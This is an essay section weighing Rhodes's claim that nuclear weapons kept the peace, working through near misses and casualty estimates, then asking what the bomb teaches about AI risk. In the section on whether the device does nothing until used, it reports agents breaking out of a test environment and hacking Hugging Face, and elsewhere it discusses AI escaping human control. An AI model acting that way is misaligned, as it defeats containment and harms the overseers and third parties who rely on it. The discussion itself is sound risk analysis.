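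India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and fired missiles at sites across the border on 7 May. Over four days the two sides attacked each other with drones, missiles and aircraft, and dozens of people died. India struck air bases well inside Pakistan, including one beside the city where the Pakistani army has its headquarters, whereas in 1999 it had not let its aircraft cross the line in Kashmir. Rhodes could say that the limit held, because both governments stopped within days, but each will now risk using more force against a nuclear-armed neighbour than it would before. Mecklin believes that some Pakistani commanders can fire battlefield nuclear weapons on their own authority in times of high tension. If he is right, a war like this could go nuclear without any decision in Islamabad.

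None of this contradicts Rhodes's thesis, which has always allowed for limited wars. But it does make the nuclear peace less valuable, since each limited war between nuclear states could become a larger one.

### Near misses and luck

A near miss is an accident, false alarm or crisis that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Rhodes told Walker that there were "some 13" of them in the Cold War, and that luck and courage had prevented nuclear use each time. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani for the London institute Chatham House, also describes thirteen cases. They date from 1962 to 2002, and a few, including the Kargil conflict, came after the Cold War.

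Rhodes's main example is from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In his telling, two of the three senior officers wanted to fire it and the third refused. He thinks the worst case was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack. Aircraft in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs. Rhodes credits President Reagan with calling a halt, but a declassified American review credits Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence officer who saw the Soviet alert and advised against matching it.

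Walker suggested that so many escapes could instead mean it is hard to start a nuclear war by mistake. Rhodes disagreed and attributed them to "dumb luck". Mueller presents the same choice in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), writing that either we are "the luckiest people in history" or people have exaggerated the risks.

These are not the only two possibilities. If each of thirteen independent incidents had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving all of them would be about one in 8,000. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of surviving all thirteen would be 51%, and at 1% each it would be 88%. Surviving thirteen incidents is therefore good evidence against the highest estimates of risk, but almost useless for choosing between 5% and 1%. Yet even 5% per incident, with thirteen incidents in about 41 years, means a yearly risk of roughly 1.6%, which would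 be unacceptably high for a power station.

Pelopidas, a French political scientist, developed the point in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017). He argues that officials and scholars overestimate how much control anyone has over a nuclear crisis. When a crisis ends well, they credit good management, even where the outcome did not depend on what the managers did or knew. He thinks historians should investigate luck as they would any other cause.

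If luck prevented some of these wars, then deterrence did not, and Rhodes cannot credit the bomb with all eighty years of peace. He can still argue that the bomb deterred deliberate war, since most of the near misses involved leaders who wanted to avoid war. The Long Now Foundation (2010), summarising one of his talks, reports that Cold War participants of every rank told him everyone knew the bombs could not be used. Deterrence may also explain some of the courage shown in the near misses, since an officer who refuses to fire a nuclear torpedo has presumably thought about the consequences.

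Jervis's argument creates a harder problem for Rhodes. Nobody would deliberately commit national suicide in response to a small provocation, so Jervis attributes much of the caution to the possibility that events will get out of control. That same possibility leads to near misses. Removing all chance of accident, for instance through the delayed deterrence that Rhodes favours, might also remove some of the fear that he believes kept the peace.

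### Lives saved and lives at risk

Rhodes accepts that the nuclear peace came with a standing danger. A rough estimate of whether the peace is worth that danger is possible, but every input is an assumption. If world wars would occur twice a century without the bomb, or 0.02 times a year, and each would kill 50 million people, then a bomb that prevents all of them saves 0.02 × 50 million, or one million, lives a year.

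If a nuclear war would kill two billion people, a one in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of such a war each year means an expected loss of one million lives a year. At any higher chance, the expected loss exceeds the gain.

The two billion is Rhodes's upper figure for a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. He told Patel that 20 million would die at once and the rest of hunger, as smoke dimmed the sun and crops failed. *Nuclear Famine* (2013) says such a war would put two billion people "at risk", but not that all of them would die. Later estimates do reach his number. An article in Scientific American puts deaths from starvation at one to two billion within two years, assuming that stored food has run out, trade has stopped and farmers have not adapted. But researchers at Los Alamos reported in 2018 that far less smoke would reach the upper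 atmosphere than these forecasts require. Without the famine, the toll would be much lower. *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start* (Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2019) estimates 50 to 125 million direct deaths, depending on the size of the bombs.

Patel also asked Rhodes how likely it is that someone will use a nuclear weapon in the next fifty years. Rhodes declined to give a number but said it was "probably higher than 10%". If it is exactly 10%, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability p satisfies (1 − p)^50 = 0.9, which makes p about 0.21%. A yearly risk of 0.05% is about a quarter of that, so the gain disappears if one use in four leads to a war that kills two billion people.

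Only one assumption changes at a time in the table. Clauset estimates the rate of one world war in 161 years. The five billion is a study's figure for a war between the United States and Russia, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Over 2 billion would die in an India-Pakistan nuclear conflict*.

| Assumption changed | Lives saved per year | Yearly chance of nuclear war that cancels the gain | Share of nuclear uses that would have to become such a war |
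|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0.05% | 1 in 4 |
| The bomb prevents only half of all world wars | 0.5 million | 0.025% | 1 in 8 |
| World wars come once in 161 years | 0.3 million | 0.016% | 1 in 14 |
| A world war kills 178 million (50 million scaled to today's population) | 3.6 million | 0.18% | 5 in 6 |
| A nuclear war kills 5 billion | 1 million | 0.02% | 1 in 10 |
| A nuclear war kills 125 million | 1 million | 0.8% | More than all of them |
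| The chance of nuclear use in fifty years is 50% | 1 million | 0.05% | 1 in 28 |

Whether the bomb saves lives on balance depends most on whether nuclear war would cause famine. If it would not, the bomb saves lives even if every use leads to a regional war. If it would, the bomb has to be very effective at preventing war and very unlikely to lead to a nuclear one. If Mueller is right that there would have been no third world war anyway, the bomb saves nobody, and any chance of nuclear war only adds to the expected deaths.

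The near misses provide a separate check, since there were thirteen in 41 years, or about one every three years. At that rate, and with the original assumptions, the expected deaths would outweigh the gain if more than about one such incident in 630 led to a war that killed two billion people. The chance of getting through thirteen incidents without such a war is 98% if the risk is one in 630 and 51% if it is one in twenty, so eighty years without a nuclear war favour the lower risk by only about two to one.

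## What Rhodes and his readers say the bomb teaches about AI

Rhodes has said little about AI, mostly in answer to interviewers' questions. He had not heard that the book had a following in the field until Patel told him in May 2023. Patel explained that AI researchers recognised their own work in the early chapters. They had seen language models improve predictably with size and could extrapolate to something like human intelligence, much as physicists in 1939 could calculate what a chain reaction would release. Patel guessed that the researchers saw themselves as about 400 pages into the book's story.

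*Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author*, a newsletter account of a visit to Rhodes's home in West Seattle, links him in its title to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Notes on Dark Sun* attributes much of the book's recent popularity to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a Manhattan Project for AI. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, by a reader who works on AI governance, focuses most on the last chapters, where scientists and politicians begin to understand what the bomb means for world politics.

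### Rhodes's own remarks

Rhodes told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that "people have no idea what's coming". He favoured laws to control it, and said laws had been somewhat successful with nuclear weapons. He also thought AI, like the bomb, would have unintended consequences, a phrase he was considering as the title of his next book. Governments had wanted the bomb to increase national power, but it ended up limiting that power. He did not say what AI's unintended consequences would be, or that AI would also limit national power.

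He was wary of using the Manhattan Project as a model for other work. He said the basic science was already known in 1939, and the remaining work was a huge engineering job. The government ran it in secret and could jail anyone who talked. "Nobody was starting a startup" to build the bomb. AI differs on both points, since private companies build the leading systems and only partly understand how they work.

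Rhodes was calmer with Walker the same year. He compared the alarm about AI to earlier moral panics over novels, films, comic books, television and video games, and expected it to settle down too. He joked that AI companies were asking senators to save them from themselves, as long as they could keep getting rich. His serious worry was the world he foresaw, in which "lies and truths are no longer distinguishable". He had no idea what would happen then. He had already asked an AI program for a thousand words in his own style, and got back a summary that was "gassy" but at least informed.

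Rhodes also told Walker that people had expected the telegraph, the telephone and the railways to bring world peace, and that it never works that way. The peace he credits to the bomb was a side effect of a weapon that governments wanted for other reasons. This gives little support to anyone who uses his book to predict that AI will bring peace.

### The hopeful argument

Some of his readers are more hopeful. If a technology would destroy whoever used it freely, rivals have a reason to hold back even when they distrust each other. The bomb may have restrained great powers in this way, so a sufficiently dangerous AI might do the same.

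Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, accepts the argument about the bomb, writing that it has "plausibly limited the risk of another world war" because direct conflict between nuclear powers could be suicidal. He does not extend this argument to AI, which he thinks might turn out better or worse. Most of his essay is about why scientists built a weapon they feared. He concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if it is feasible.

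One of Tallarita's reasons comes from Rhodes, who wrote in the anniversary foreword that "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence". Another is fear of a rival. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb. He began taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he had not missed a night. He later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Tallarita also cites prestige, since states came to treat nuclear weapons as markers of national power.

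These are all reasons to build, and fear of the bomb did very little to prevent building. The United States and the Soviet Union built about 70,000 nuclear weapons between them. Rhodes describes restraint in using weapons they had already built. If the danger of AI begins when someone builds it, restraint has to come earlier than it did with the bomb.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tried to solve this problem in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that states deter one another from building a dominant AI. A government that saw a rival close to building one would threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try to build one. They called this mutual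 assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combined it with controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with efforts to stay competitive, and they did not expect voluntary pauses to end the race.

The nuclear record is discouraging for this plan. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but nobody attacked the Soviet bomb programme in the four years when only the United States had the weapon. American officials discussed striking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Governments have sabotaged weak states' projects but tolerated those of strong states, which are the ones the plan depends on sabotaging. Its supporters can answer that a cyberattack is cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran without starting a war, though Iran went on enriching uranium.

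A race might also end before the rivals reach a balance. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open*, recalls H. G. Wells's hope that atomic bombs would force humanity into a world government, and answers, "Sorry, Wells. It was a nice thought." He imagines instead that the first country to get the bomb would be unstoppable in battle. The United States was that country and did not conquer the world, but it had few bombs until 1949, and each took slow industrial work to build. A leading AI that sped up its own improvement could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close.

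### Whether the danger is visible and certain

After August 1945, nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon would do to a city. Engineers could measure a bomb's power in kilotons, and anyone could look at photographs of Hiroshima. Their calculations were sometimes badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that lithium-7, more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. But a mistake of this kind only made the bomb more frightening.

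With AI, even the experts disagree about whether the worst can happen. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Elon Musk predicts an age of abundance but sees a 10–20% chance that killer robots will murder everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says "we're toast". But the computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball treats the prospect of extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

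Physicists doubted the bomb too. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) quotes a 1942 letter to Stalin in which the physicist Georgi Flerov said the main objection to uranium research was that success would be too good to be true. One explosion ended these doubts, and an AI disaster might do the same if it were bad enough to convince the sceptics and small enough to survive. But nothing guarantees a disaster of that size, and believing in the danger may not change people's behaviour much. Tallarita has worried about superintelligence since 2015 but admits that the worry has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

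### Whether the harm falls on whoever starts it

A leader who launches nuclear missiles at a nuclear power can expect missiles in return. An AI that escaped all human control would also harm its makers. For this reason Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants governments, including those of the United States and China, to work together to stop the development of such an AI. His argument is the best case for applying Rhodes's thesis to AI, because rivals would face the same danger even if their interests differed.

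The incentives differ in one respect, however, because a government can avoid retaliation by launching no missiles but is still exposed to a rival's dangerous AI even if it builds none itself.

Suppose a state gains G from a powerful AI that stays under control and loses L from one that does not, and the chance of losing control is p. If nobody else would build it, the state gains on average only if (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the state should stop at any risk above 10%. Now suppose that if it stops, a rival will build the same system with the same p. Stopping then gives up G without reducing the risk, so building looks better at any p below 1. The case for building is weaker if both would build, since two projects are riskier than one. The conclusion reverses if each side will stop provided the other does, and each can check that the other has stopped, which would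 require something like Bohr's open world.

Rivals can also be imaginary. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, but the Americans did not know this and kept racing. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Rhodes told Patel this was in May 1945, though Rotblat had left some months earlier.

Lesser harms from AI mostly fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that releases a tool for faking video suffers little from the fakes, and Rhodes's fear about truth concerns this sort of damage. Mutual fear can therefore restrain only the most extreme uses of AI, and those are the uses people disagree most about whether AI makes possible.

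### Whether the actors are few and identifiable

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Making them requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are produced in large plants. A missile's flight path also shows where it was launched. The most advanced AI also comes from a few makers, mainly American and Chinese companies. They need huge data centres full of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments that wanted to limit training would at least know where to look.

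A finished model is much harder to contain. It is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no inspector can then collect the copies. The number of actors matters when a single defector can cause the disaster. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two actors, 63% for nine and 36% for twenty.

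Patel raised a related danger with Rhodes. A biologist had once reassured Rhodes that evolution had already tried the worst combinations, so a laboratory was very unlikely to produce anything worse. Patel answered that AI models of proteins might help someone find a smallpox virus that binds far better to human cells. Rhodes replied by citing the Soviet Union's secret smallpox weapons programme. He granted that such things could happen but thought biological weapons were generally ineffective because they could infect the attacker's own people. That risk might deter a government but would hardly deter a group willing to die.

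The small number of leading AI companies gives their staff some power. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a moral and political responsibility. The Manhattan Project is an odd example of this influence, because its scientists lost control of the bomb as soon as it worked. Rhodes told Patel that most of the scientists he interviewed regretted how governments had handled their work. AI researchers are better placed, at least for now, because their employers still own what they make.

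### Whether the device does nothing until someone uses it

Rhodes often says that nuclear weapons are only machines, which people can take apart. A warhead in a bunker cannot make plans or copy itself. People can still lose track of one, and Rhodes told Walker about an American aircraft that crossed the country with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. But nothing exploded, and an unused warhead costs its owner only storage and upkeep.

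AI systems can already act in ways their developers never authorised. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. No government had decided on this attack, so there was no decision for deterrence to prevent.

Supporters of the comparison can point out that these agents still ran on computers that people owned and could switch off. The agents also wrote down their reasoning and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which gave investigators an unusually full record. But switching models off is expensive, because an AI company earns money only while they run, and it earns more as it lets them do more unsupervised. A government loses no income by leaving its missiles in their silos.

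### Whether there is time to learn

Frisch and Peierls described deterrence five years before anyone had an atomic bomb. The world then had time to get used to deterrence. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Rhodes expects societies to learn slowly. He told Walker about the work of the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti, who found that a new source of energy needs about fifty years to reach a tenth of the market and another fifty to reach half.

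With AI, people may not have decades. Garton Ash found that experts in Silicon Valley expected AI to begin training its own successors within a couple of years, and then to progress very rapidly. Soares is at least as worried, but he told the Carnegie Endowment that the timing is "really hard to call".

One advantage with AI is that people can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. They can also study the history of the bomb, which Ord (2022) recommends as a case study because scientists in several countries knew in advance that their work might have enormous consequences. But advance warning did not prevent the arms race, and the near misses of the Cold War came long after everyone understood the danger. An earlier article in Common Dreams concludes that humanity has "narrowly survived the nuclear age". Castle Bravo's designers could correct their calculations after the test,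 but the makers of an AI that escaped control might not get a second attempt.

### Whether AI could undo the nuclear peace

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. Rhodes's argument holds only if each great power is sure that some of its rival's weapons would survive any attack. If AI removed that certainty, a large war might again look winnable.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the possibility with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. AI might help an attacker find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or improve missile defences. The first country with these abilities could coerce the others.

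Destroying every nuclear launcher at once is extremely hard. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of destroying them all, the attacker could miss only about one launcher in 950 on average. Since Rhodes thinks one or two surviving warheads are enough to deter, even very good AI might not make the attack worth trying. Launch networks are a bigger worry, because one successful cyberattack could disable many launchers together. Britain guards against this by giving its submarine commanders sealed letters with orders to follow if the government is destroyed.

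Better missile defence would be a particular problem for the abolition Rhodes favours. He told Walker that an imperfect shield is useless against a thousand warheads but might work against ten or five. A shield that stops 95% of warheads would let through about 50 of a thousand, but it would have a 60% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of ten. An AI-improved shield would therefore become more useful to whoever had it as the nuclear powers disarmed.

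Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that AI could make the nuclear world much more dangerous even if deterrence survives. It could set off arms races, encourage riskier postures and leave leaders very little time to respond. Suspicion alone could cause some of these effects, since a government that fears its submarines are vulnerable may build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader would let a machine decide whether to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep that decision with humans, which the paper says was easy because neither would have considered anything else. But a leader who keeps the decision may still depend on a machine for the warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm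 because a real attack would have used far more. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked in another conversation with Rodriguez whether an AI would have judged as well. He thinks competition will push armies to act faster than people can follow. If that happens, an officer in Petrov's place might not have time to doubt the machine.
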